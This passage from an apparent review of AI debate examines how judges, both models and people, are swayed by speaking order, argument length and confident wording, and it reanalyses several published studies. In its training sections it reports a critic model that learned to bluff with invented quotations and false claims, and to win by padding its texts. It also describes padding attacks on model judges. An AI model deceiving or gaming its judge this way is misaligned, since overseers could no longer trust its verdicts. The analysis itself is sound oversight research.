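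Even this comparison understates the effect, because a share that is already low cannot fall much further. Ignoring differences in argument quality, the preference for the last speaker is about 0.35 with the labels A and B and about 0.45 with the labels 1 and −1, on the scale used earlier for the side preference b.

GPT-4's preference for the last speaker was much weaker. It picked that speaker in 715 of 1,299 debates (55%) with the labels A and B, and in 53% or 54% with the other labels.

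The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 52 transcripts from IQ2, a collection of live debates that are about eleven times as long on average. The order and labels of the two sides in the prompt nearly decided the verdict. Con won 94% of the debates when it was listed second and labelled B, 35% when it had only one of these advantages, and 4% when it had neither. The last speaker won 30 of the 52 debates. The researchers count this as confirmation of the order effect, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

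### Why 50% is the wrong benchmark

A fair judge might pick last speakers more than half the time, so 50% may be the wrong baseline for GPT-3.5's 64%. Last speakers won half of the debates in the balanced sample, but balancing wins and losses doesn't balance the quality of the arguments. Suppose last speakers on debate.org usually argued better because they had one more chance to reply. Voters make mistakes, so last speakers would have lost some debates in which they made the better case. A fair judge would give them those debates, and would therefore pick them more than half the time.

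We can estimate by how much. Voters on debate.org picked the last speaker in about 67.5% of debates, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters on 82% of debates in an unbalanced sample. A judge that agreed with the voters just as often, and also picked the last speaker in 67.5% of ordinary debates, would favour last speakers no more than the voters do. It would disagree with the voters on 18 of every 100 debates, picking the last speaker in nine of them and the other speaker in nine, because an uneven split would make it pick the last speaker more or less often than the voters do.

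This judge picks the last speaker in 58.5 of the 67.5 debates that the last speaker won (87%) and in 9 of the 32.5 that the last speaker lost (28%). The balanced sample weights the two groups equally, so the judge would pick the last speaker 57% of the time.

GPT-3.5's 64% is still above this benchmark. For GPT-4, which agreed with the voters on 84% of debates, the same calculation gives about 56%, and its actual figure was 55%. GPT-4 may therefore have favoured last speakers no more than the voters did, and the voters may have had good reasons for favouring them.

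Con posted last in 78% of the original debates, whatever their length, so its lower win rate in four-round debates can't be explained by it speaking last less often in them. Balancing the sample equalises how often each side spoke last but can't remove differences between members who opened debates and members who accepted challenges.

### Sequential debates between four models

In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues could choose which debater spoke first. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 on which all four debater models gave the same opinion when the question was reworded.

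The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the sequential format, every pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for 290 debates per pair.

Each model spoke second half the time, so if order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290, even if one model was much stronger. A total of 163 or more would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain.

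The imbalance in that pairing, where o3 won 76% of the debates, explains little of the difference. A judge's preference does change fewer verdicts when one side is clearly stronger, but the effect here is small. If the judge favored the second debater with b = 0.25, that debater would win about 174 of 290 debates between equal models and about 167 between models as unequal as these two.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased toward the second debater. The judge may have given more weight to the text it read last, but the second debater may also have made a better case because it had more chances to reply. A swap test can't separate these two explanations in a sequential debate.

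A third explanation is that the opener had the advantage of choosing a side, rather than of speaking first. The second debater had to take the other side. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the opener's own opinion. For instance, a model whose opinion was that people should do their duty might be given a description of a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The openers often switched to the side the judge would like.

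The real judge had no such character, however, and was told to be objective. Many openers had therefore given up their own position to suit an imaginary judge. This probably hurt them, because Carro and colleagues also found that models argue less persuasively against their own opinions.

The judge's own views made the choice of side even more important. Across the twelve sequential debates on a question, the judge picked the same side 85.9% of the time, regardless of who defended it. If the openers chose the side that the judge disliked in 60% of debates, the second debater would win 57% of the time (0.60 × 85.9% + 0.40 × 14.1%), or 166 of 290 debates. That would be a significant advantage even if neither the order of the texts nor the chance to reply had any effect.

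The experiment's existing data allow two cleaner comparisons. One uses the questions on which the two models chose opposite sides. On those questions, each model defended the same side in both debates and only who spoke first changed, so an order effect couldn't come from the choice of side.

The researchers also ran the same pairings as simultaneous debates, in which each model defended both sides and the judge read every transcript in both orders. They averaged the two orders to remove position bias. Comparing them instead would show how much Claude 3.5 Haiku favours the text it reads second when neither debater had the advantage of replying. Any advantage beyond that for the second debater in the sequential debates would have to come from something else.

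Alternating which model spoke first kept the order effect from distorting the debaters' ranking. In sequential debates, o3 had an Elo score of 107.6, compared with 110.7 in simultaneous ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second in both. An experimenter who only wants to know which model argues best can therefore use either format, as long as each model speaks first equally often.

### People reading detective stories

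The third experiment is the only one with human judges and known correct answers. Liu and colleagues at Brown University had language models write debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns, each retelling the facts, then making its accusation, then giving a rebuttal. The 369 judges hadn't read the stories. Each judge read one debate in order, could look back, and gave a single verdict at the end.

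When the culprit's accuser spoke first, 63% of the judges picked the right suspect, compared with 41% when the accuser spoke second. In the four debates with no style manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

In the earlier model, accuracies of 63% and 41% give a discrimination of d ≈ 0.05 and a preference for the first speaker of b ≈ 0.28. The judges could hardly tell the culprit from the innocent suspect, so removing the preference would not have raised their average accuracy of 52%. For the unmanipulated debates alone, d is about 0.11 and b is about 0.56.

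In Liu and colleagues' study, each story kept one speaking order throughout, so the 22-point gap could mean that people favour the first speaker, or that the first two mysteries were easier. They write that they could estimate the order effect without confounding because the culprit's accuser spoke first in half of the debates, but that balance does not separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

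The accuracy for each story helps to show which. The human figures in the table cover only the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, so they don't average exactly to 63% and 41%. The researchers also had six language models judge the same 68 debates to check their manipulations, and the last column pools the models' verdicts.

| Story | Who spoke first | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
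|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | culprit's accuser | 72% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | culprit's accuser | 66% | 34% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 71% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 56% |

People did better on both stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. But with only four stories, the two easiest would both be in that group one time in six by chance. Accuracy on the last two stories also differed by 22 points, as much as the supposed order effect, even though they had the same speaking order.

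The first speaker, whether right or wrong, received 72%, 66%, 49% and 71% of the votes in the four stories, in the order listed. Treating each story as a single observation gives an average of 64%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 81%. The paper's p-value of less than 0.001 assumes that the 369 judges are independent observations, which is appropriate for conclusions about these particular debates but not about debates in general. The figures for unmanipulated debates, 75% and 32%, are based on even less evidence, with only two transcripts each.

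The judges' explanations suggest that the stories differed in their physical evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, marks from high heels in the carpet pointed to the culprit. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom suspected a colonel with large coat pockets. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, only three explanations relied on physical evidence. The accuser may have had less evidence to use in those stories, regardless of speaking order.

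The paper also reports that judges chose the side with the manipulated style 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The researchers manipulated each side equally often in every story, so this gap reflects the same lead for the first speaker in the same four stories and is not independent evidence of an order effect.

### The same debates with model judges

The model judges showed almost the reverse of the human result. Across all their verdicts, they were right 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63% when the accuser spoke second. They picked the second speaker in 246 of 408 verdicts (60%), while people picked the first speaker in 61% of theirs. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare people and models but left the comparison out of the final analysis.

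Both groups read identical texts, so if the culprit's accuser had a better case in the first two stories, both should have done better on them. People chose the first speaker more often than the models did in all four stories, by 20 to 32 points. Four stories are few, and people and models may find different evidence convincing. Even so, this is better evidence that the two kinds of judge differ than the 63% and 41% are that people prefer the first speaker.

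The way the researchers selected debates is unlikely to explain the difference. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it. They manipulated the first and second speakers equally often, so this rule should not favour either.

The six models did not all lean the same way. The table shows how often each picked the second speaker in the 68 debates.

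| Judge | Verdicts for the second speaker |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 52 (76%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 (74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 (65%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 (63%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 (44%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 (40%) |

Claude Haiku 4.5's result fits its very strong preference for the second text in the summary comparisons described earlier. Other totals reflect the stories more than the speaking order. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview picked the first speaker in all 34 debates about the quarterback and the briefcase, but in only 4 of the 34 about the necklace and the trophy. It apparently picked the same suspect in nearly every debate about a given story. When a judge does this, its verdict on a new version of the same story adds little information.

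The researchers could separate the effect of order from that of the story without writing new debates. The transcripts look sequential, but the models that wrote them never saw their opponents' wording. They wrote the accusations independently, and for the rebuttals they received only a fixed summary of the claim they had to answer. The second speaker therefore had no extra information, and the two sides could swap places with little or no editing. If half of each story's readers saw the culprit's accuser first and the other half saw the same accuser second, the difference between the two groups would measure the order effect.

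The researchers would still have to vary the label and the listing separately, as Liu, Liu and He did with GPT-3.5, to be sure that speaking order is what matters.

### One, two or three turns in training

A debate format also determines whether a false claim gets an answer. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared a format in which a solver speaks first and a critic has the last word with two others. In one, the solver takes the only turn and there is no critic. In the other, the solver rebuts the critic in a third turn and so has the last word.

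The Matthews correlation coefficient measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily during training as the solver learned to win votes with wrong answers. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal brought no further gain.

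The rebuttal did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the correlation held up best in the three-turn format and worst with the solution alone, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the weakened judge and three turns, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and two turns.

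The texts suggest why. In the two-turn format with the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic, and the solver had no turn to object. The standard judge worked through the mathematics itself, so it needed the solver's objection less.

The rebuttal gives the solver the last word, adds another text, and lets the solver correct a false criticism, so this experiment doesn't measure a preference for the last speaker. If the judge merely favoured whoever spoke last, the solver would win more votes with a rebuttal whether its solution was right or wrong.

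The higher correlation could come from better information, but a change in the judge's preference could also raise it. If the critic had been winning nearly every debate by speaking last, a reply from the solver that restored the balance would make the verdicts more informative, even if it contained nothing of substance. The researchers could test this by comparing a real rebuttal with a closing text that repeats the solution without answering the critic.

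A fixed speaking order can also limit what the debaters learn if the judge strongly favors the last speaker. Many training methods compare several responses to the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so giving every critic one extra vote out of eight for speaking last doesn't change the comparison. But if the critic got all eight votes whatever it wrote, good and bad critiques would earn the same reward, and neither debater could learn anything from the verdict.

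### Why the results differ

The table compares the share of verdicts for the last speaker and whether that speaker could respond to what the opponent had actually written.

| Debates | Judge | Could the last speaker respond to the opponent's text? | Verdicts for the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| debate.org, balanced sample, labels A and B | GPT-3.5 | yes | 64% |
| debate.org, balanced sample, labels A and B | GPT-4 | yes | 55% |
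| Moral and other opinion questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | significantly above 50% in five of six pairings |
| Detective stories | 369 people | no | 39% |
| Detective stories | six models | no | 60% |

The chance to respond to the opponent could explain part of the pattern. On debate.org and in the sequential debates of Carro and colleagues, the last speaker could find and attack the weak point in the opponent's case. In the detective debates, both sides answered a summary written in advance, so speaking later brought no such benefit. If the advantage of speaking last came entirely from better replies, it should disappear in the detective debates.

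Among the human judges, the advantage of speaking last reversed. One possible reason is that the first speaker introduced the case. The judges knew nothing about the story, and the first text they read was a retelling that emphasised the facts useful to one side. The second speaker then had to retell events that the judges already knew in another version. The rules also barred new evidence from the rebuttals, which left less for a final text to add. Debaters on debate.org, by contrast, could use their last post to make a point that the opponent could not answer.

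Barnes's lay judges favoured the team that spoke last, while the readers of detective stories leaned toward the side that spoke first. These results don't contradict each other, because memory probably mattered little in the detective debates, which were only about 600 to 830 words long. A spectator at a university debating final listens for most of an hour and can't go back to the opening speech.

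People and models disagreed about the same detective debates, so the format can't explain the difference. The labels might, since the second speaker was always Side B and was listed second in the question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured both the label B and the second position on debate.org. If newer models do the same, they could favour the second speaker even if speaking order had no effect. The human judges saw the same labels but favoured the first speaker.

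The effect sizes are also hard to compare, because the debates differed in difficulty. Readers of the detective stories were right barely more often than chance, whereas GPT-4 agreed with the debate.org voters on more than four in five debates. Their preferences may therefore be closer in strength than the 22-point and 10-point gaps suggest.

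## Argument length

The rules usually fix the speaking order, but a debater chooses how much to write. A debater who writes more may present more evidence, answer more of the opponent's points, or just use more words. In the waterworks debate, Bob could use extra space to quote a log entry about a fuel delivery to support his claim that the pump ran on diesel. He could explain why the lights in the control room don't matter. Or he could describe the mechanic's letter at length and repeat his conclusion.

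The fuel delivery and the explanation of the lights make Bob's case better, so a judge who moves toward him is plainly making a mistake only if the repetition is the reason. Longer arguments may win more often because they make a better case, so experimenters who want to establish a length preference have to lengthen an argument without improving it.

Length can also be a reasonable clue. If debaters with a strong case usually have more to say, a judge who can't follow the details might be right to favor the longer argument. But length becomes an unreliable clue once debaters are rewarded for winning, because a debater with a weak case can easily make its argument longer by repeating itself.

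### When people count arguments

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested when people treat the number of arguments as a sign of strength. Students read a message in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. It contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students believed the change would affect them, while others believed it would come too late to affect them.

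Students who did not expect to take the exam agreed more with a message that gave nine arguments than with one that gave three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to take it found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that people who give a message little thought use the number of arguments as a shortcut, while people who think hard about it evaluate each argument.

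The nine-argument message was longer and made more points, so the experiment can't show whether the unaffected students responded to its length or to the number of arguments. There was also no opponent to point out the weak arguments. Still, the experiment suggests that padding works best on inattentive judges and may backfire with attentive ones. Attention protects judges only if they can recognise a weak argument, which is harder for a judge who has never seen the log.

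### Padding tests on model judges

Zheng and colleagues tested model judges with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the new list before the old one, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%, but its gap from the other two is too large to be due to chance. All three judges rated identical answers as a tie, but the weaker two apparently did not detect that the two halves of the padded list made the same points in different words.

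A judge could fail this attack for reasons other than a preference for extra words. It might count the items in the list, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students may have done with arguments, and a ten-item list looks as if it makes twice as many points. The judges may also have preferred GPT-4's phrasing to the original.

Newer tests pad text in other ways. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences from the answer at its end. A simple program can do this in any language, and the repetition adds no new content, but it is easier to spot than the padding a skilled debater would write. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) pads more naturally by having a model add redundant sentences that are on topic and match the original style, but the experimenter has to trust the model not to add a new point.

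*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has GPT-4o pad only the worse of two answers, to about one and a half times its length. A judge that prefers longer answers should become less accurate on these pairs, and a judge that dislikes padding should become more accurate. GPT-4o is not allowed to introduce new facts or arguments, but it can include "additional examples that restate existing points". A good example can make a claim clearer or more convincing, so even this test does not hold the content entirely fixed.

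Padding tests are more informative when they also include pairs in which the longer answer is better. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) used some pairs in which the longer answer contained filler and others in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one. This paper is separate from Shi and colleagues' study of position bias, which has the same main title.

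| Judges | Preference for the longer answer when it contained filler |
|---|---|
| Pro, Flash and Llama | +0.24 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.12 |

Positive scores mean that a judge favoured the longer answer. All the judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. A judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%, so this test alone can't distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length. Together, the two tests show that Claude and GPT-4o could reward a fuller answer without rewarding filler. They also show that length preference varies between models and can reverse, so a researcher has to test the particular judge.

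*AudioJudge* (2025) tested for the preference in models that judge recorded speech. It used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as tied, where one transcript was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other. Every model favoured the longer answers by a statistically significant margin. This is weaker evidence than a padding test because the answers had different content, and answers rated as tied may not contain equally good information.

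The preference hardly affected the overall ranking of the systems in that study, and GPT-4o-Audio's ranking still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human one. According to the paper, this was because length mattered mainly in close comparisons, ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the preference did not favour particular systems. The last reason would not hold if one debater consistently wrote more than its opponents.

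### Correcting for length afterwards

Researchers can also leave the answers as they are and correct the verdicts statistically. The best-known method comes from Dubois and colleagues' *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a model judge compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline model's. In its original version, a chatbot could raise its win rate by writing longer answers.

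As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

log-odds of a win = m + i + cL

Here m is the chatbot, i the instruction, L the difference in length and c the strength of the judge's response to length. The researchers use the fitted equation to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They set L to zero, calculate the probability of a win for each instruction and average the results.

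Suppose m and i add up to −0.2 for a chatbot and its longer answers contribute 0.6. The total of 0.4 corresponds to a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the win rate is 45%, so the chatbot looks slightly worse than the baseline instead of better.

*RainbowPO* reports that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. In Chatbot Arena, people vote between anonymous chatbots. Length control also made AlpacaEval harder to game with long answers. The higher correlation is good evidence that the uncorrected judge gave length more weight than the voters did. It doesn't show that the voters weighted length correctly, since padding may have impressed them too.

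The regression can't distinguish useful length from useless length either. If a chatbot's longer answers win because they are more complete, c will include some of that advantage, and setting L to zero will remove it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short answers from every chatbot to estimate the effect of length reliably. If a chatbot always writes twice as much as the baseline, the performance of its shorter answers has to be extrapolated. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each chatbot's answers vary enough in length, and the paper suggests prompting chatbots whose answers don't to write at different lengths.

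Researchers could apply the same correction to debates by using the difference in word count between the two sides. But the debater with the correct answer may write more because it has more evidence to quote. Removing the whole effect of length would then also reduce the judge's ability to recognise the better case.

### Longer arguments in debates between models

In one of their methods for improving debaters, Khan and colleagues had a second model criticise each argument and the debater revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were often much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge preferred longer ones.

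Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length in a tournament on 291 reading-comprehension questions. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated, with instructions to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The debaters' Elo ratings rose noticeably with the length of their arguments, and the researchers concluded that model judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are of lower quality.

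The tournament supports a weaker conclusion because a debater with 300 words can quote more of the story and answer more objections than one with 100. Its higher rating may therefore partly reflect a better case. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the length preference is difficult to separate from argument quality. They could have separated the two by padding the 100-word arguments to 300 words without adding content and having the same judge assess both versions.

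Three of their other results show why the content of the extra text matters:

- **Evidence and prose.** The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could show only quotations from the story. It was less accurate when they could add arguments to the quotations, and least accurate when they could use only arguments. The added prose helped the debater with the wrong answer, even though it left the evidence in place.
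- **More rounds.** The researchers extended debates to as many as six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy remained high, but weaker judges became less accurate, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy falling significantly after two rounds. An extra round lets the correct side rebut a false claim, but it also gives the other side another chance to mislead.
- **Human mistakes.** When people picked the wrong answer in a debate, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had failed to answer the opponent adequately in 26%. A verdict could have more than one cause.

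The human mistakes in particular suggest that correct debaters need better evidence and rebuttals more than they need extra words.

### What a word limit fixes

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected anything shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Consultants, who had no opponent, had a target of 200 words and a range of 140 to 300. A three-round transcript could therefore be at most 900 words long in both conditions, which kept either method from giving the judge far more text than the other.

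Models don't follow length instructions exactly. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. The researchers therefore generated three candidates for each argument and discarded those outside the length range. If too few remained, they used rejected candidates, shortening any that were too long and marking the cut, which let a judge see that the argument was incomplete. They tried to keep quotations intact when they cut.

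These limits prevent a 100-word argument from facing a 300-word one, but one debater can still write more than twice as much as the other (150 words against 70). The way arguments were selected may also favour longer ones. In the experiments comparing debate with consultancy, a debater wrote 16 candidates for each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it judged most persuasive. If GPT-4-Turbo favours longer arguments as a judge, it probably favours them when selecting candidates too. Comparing the average word counts of the selected and discarded candidates would show whether this happened.

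A word limit also doesn't control how debaters use their words. Bob could present one piece of evidence as four separate points, which might impress a judge who counts arguments. And a limit can favour the side that makes more claims if those claims take longer to refute than to state. Alice can write in one short sentence that the engine was due for a service, but Bob has to quote page 33 and explain that the mechanic postponed it. If Alice makes ten claims like this in 150 words, Bob can't answer them all in the same space.

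A length limit matters more when the verdicts are used for training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without one, the critic learned to win by writing longer and longer texts. A limit stops that growth, but a judge that prefers longer arguments will still reward debaters for writing right up to it. To prevent this, researchers would have to make the judge less sensitive to padding or require both sides to write the same amount.

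### Four manipulations in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested whether longer arguments and three other manipulations influence people in the detective debates from the previous section. In each manipulated debate, they rewrote only one side's accusation and rebuttal. Since they manipulated each accuser equally often, a judge who always favoured the manipulated side would be right half the time.

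- **Length.** The debater gave a second reason for its position, with supporting facts and an explanation. The planned accusation grew from three sentences to five, and the rebuttal from five to seven.
- **Anchoring.** The debater chose one fact or interpretation from early in the debate and kept returning to it, presenting it as the standard against which the judge should weigh everything else.
- **Fallacies.** The debater used one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning. Examples are attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim (a straw man) and pretending that only two explanations are possible (a false dilemma).
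- **Jargon.** The debater described ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language to sound more authoritative, without adding evidence.

Across all four manipulations, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points), so about 58.6% of judges chose that side instead of the 50% expected if the manipulations had no effect. The table shows the estimate for each manipulation.

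| Manipulation | Judges | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, even before the researchers corrected for testing four at once. After the correction, the p-value for length was 0.209. The researchers also found no evidence that the effects differed in size (p = 0.956), so the results don't show that length works better than jargon. Detecting an 11-point effect with 80% probability would have required about 155 judges, roughly twice as many as saw the longer arguments.

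The length result also can't show that people prefer padding, because the longer version contained another reason. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, the longer accusation against the innocent colonel used both prepared reasons, that he had gone to a restroom near the bedroom and that his baggy suit had large pockets. One judge who read a longer version and accused the wrong man found it more persuasive because it drew attention to the pockets, not simply because it was longer.

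Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, since the debater had to use the same facts. Fallacies change the reasoning as well as the style, and anchoring changes which facts the debater emphasises. Jargon's estimated effect of 7.2 points is therefore easier to interpret, but very uncertain.

The way the researchers chose debates may have inflated the effects. They kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one model judge toward the manipulated side and none away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and longer or more technical arguments chosen at random might influence people less. This selection is suitable for studying debaters that search for weaknesses in the judge, but not for estimating how much ordinary differences in style matter.

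It is unclear whether manipulating the first speaker's text helped that speaker. Judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in unmanipulated debates, 66.9% when the first speaker's text was manipulated and 49.7% when the second speaker's was. If the manipulations helped both speakers, the unmanipulated figure should lie between the other two, but it is higher than both. It comes from only 72 judges and four transcripts, so chance may explain why it was so high. The unmanipulated figure doesn't affect the pooled estimate, which compares manipulated debates with each other.

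### When readers noticed the manipulation

After choosing a suspect, the judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way, which the questionnaire defined as using style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. They were not good at detecting the manipulations. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55.2% reported some bias, compared with 48.6% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 29.6% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11.1% identified the type of manipulation. Judges recognised length most often, with 20.8% identifying it correctly, compared with about 8% for each of the other types.

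Of the 88 judges who named the manipulated side as biased, 47.7% had chosen it as the winner, compared with 63.2% of the other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that people may discount an argument when they notice manipulation. But people may also call a side biased because they have just voted against it. Of the judges who voted against the manipulated side, 37% later named it as biased, compared with 24% of those who voted for it. Both comparisons describe the same association, and they don't show whether the suspicion came before the verdict.

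Researchers could ask the judges about bias before their verdict, but the question might make them more suspicious. A better test would be to warn a random half of the judges about the manipulations before they read the debate.

Judges who named the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others (52.3% against 51.2%). The manipulated side accused the real culprit half the time, so a judge who notices padding and automatically votes against it will reject correct answers as often as wrong ones. To become more accurate, the judge has to ignore the padding and assess the remaining evidence.

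Knowing about a manipulation in advance did not seem to help judges either. Those who said they were familiar with the type used in their debate favoured the manipulated side as often as those who did not.

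## Confident tone and expert-sounding style

The jargon manipulation made ordinary facts sound like an expert's findings. A debater can also use confidence cues, which are wordings that express certainty without adding reasons. For example, when Bob writes "proves beyond dispute" instead of "suggests", the judge learns nothing new about page 33.

A speaker's confidence can also help a listener tell true claims from false ones. It does so when the speaker is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims they call 90% certain are true. Suppose a speaker uses the word "certainly" for 60% of their true claims and 10% of their false ones. A listener who thought a claim was as likely to be true as false should raise its probability to 86% on hearing the word, because true claims are six times as likely to come with it. But debaters who are rewarded for winning have little reason to reserve "certainly"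 for what they know. If both debaters use it for every claim, true or false, the listener should stay at 50%.

The judge's confidence in the verdict is distinct from how confident the debater sounds. A debater who sounds certain might make the judge more confident, but might also make the judge suspicious.

### What people infer from confidence

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone called this the confidence heuristic in 2004. They asked people to compare two financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident.

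Research on courtroom speech has found similar results. In 1978, Bonnie Erickson and colleagues presented the same testimony in a "powerful" and a "powerless" style, and people found the witness more credible in the powerful style. The powerless style contained intensifiers such as "very" as well as hedges and hesitations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expressed uncertainty. It also suggests that adding emphatic words doesn't reliably make a speaker sound authoritative.

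A group's certainty can also influence people. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that 6.6% of participants changed their verdict in a treatment based on group certainty, 8.9% in one based on controversy, and 3.2% in the control group. Both treatments concerned a group's opinions, which may be real evidence, so the results are of little use for predicting the effect of a single debater's wording.

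Confidence can backfire when a speaker turns out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in 2007 that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one. They attribute this to people judging how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, once the facts are available.

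### Why a rebuttal might punish overconfidence

This finding suggests how debate could discourage unwarranted confidence. If Alice says that the pump's engine was "certainly" out of service, Bob can quote page 33 and show that she was sure of something false. The judge should then trust her other claims less. A consultant, who has no opponent, is much less likely to be caught this way.

Whether overconfidence helps a debater depends on how often the opponent exposes it. Suppose sounding certain raises a debater's chance of winning by g percentage points if the claim survives and lowers it by l points if the opponent refutes it. If the opponent refutes the claim with probability p, sounding certain helps on average when (1 − p)g > pl, or equivalently when p < g/(g + l). With a gain of 4 points and a loss of 12, it helps on average when the probability of refutation is below 25%.

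If opponents refute 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a debater should sound certain only about the true ones. Confident wording would then again be evidence that a claim is true. If opponents refute only 20% of false claims, a debater should sound certain about everything.

The argument assumes that the judge will recognise that the refutation is correct, remember how confidently the debater made the original claim, and trust the debater less as a result. In Tenney's experiments, people knew that the witness had made an error, whereas a debate judge hears about the error from an opponent who also wants to win and may be bluffing. Verified quotations help because the judge can check at least part of the accusation.

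The opponent also needs a turn to reply. Nobody can refute the last text of a debate, so p is zero there, and a confident tone carries no penalty unless the judge notices the overclaim without help. The critic's bluffs in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues went unanswered because nobody had a turn to reply to them.

### Style and substance in staged debates

Researchers studied style in debates between people before they tested its effect on model judges. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) analysed 118 public debates from the IQ2 series. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

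The researchers counted hedges, formal words, emotional words, questions and many other features of each side's language. Using these features alone, their model predicted the winner of 66.1% of the debates, and 73.7% when it also estimated which topics were inherently strong for each side. For example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for opponents of the death penalty, however they phrase it. Applause and laughter alone predicted the winner of 58.5% of the debates.

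The improvement from 66.1% to 73.7% amounts to nine debates. It supports the view that audiences respond to more than style, but it doesn't show how much of their vote depends on style and how much on content, because the model inferred each topic's strength partly from the speakers' language. For example, speakers used more negative emotion and said "we" more often on strong topics, and used more positive language and said "you" more often on weak ones.

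Human ratings provide more independent evidence. People who did not know the results rated 44.4% of the winning sides' topics as strong, compared with 30.1% of the losing sides'. A correlation between confident language and winning would therefore be hard to interpret, because speakers with a good case have more reason to sound confident and might have won in any tone.

### Adding hedges and certainty to an answer

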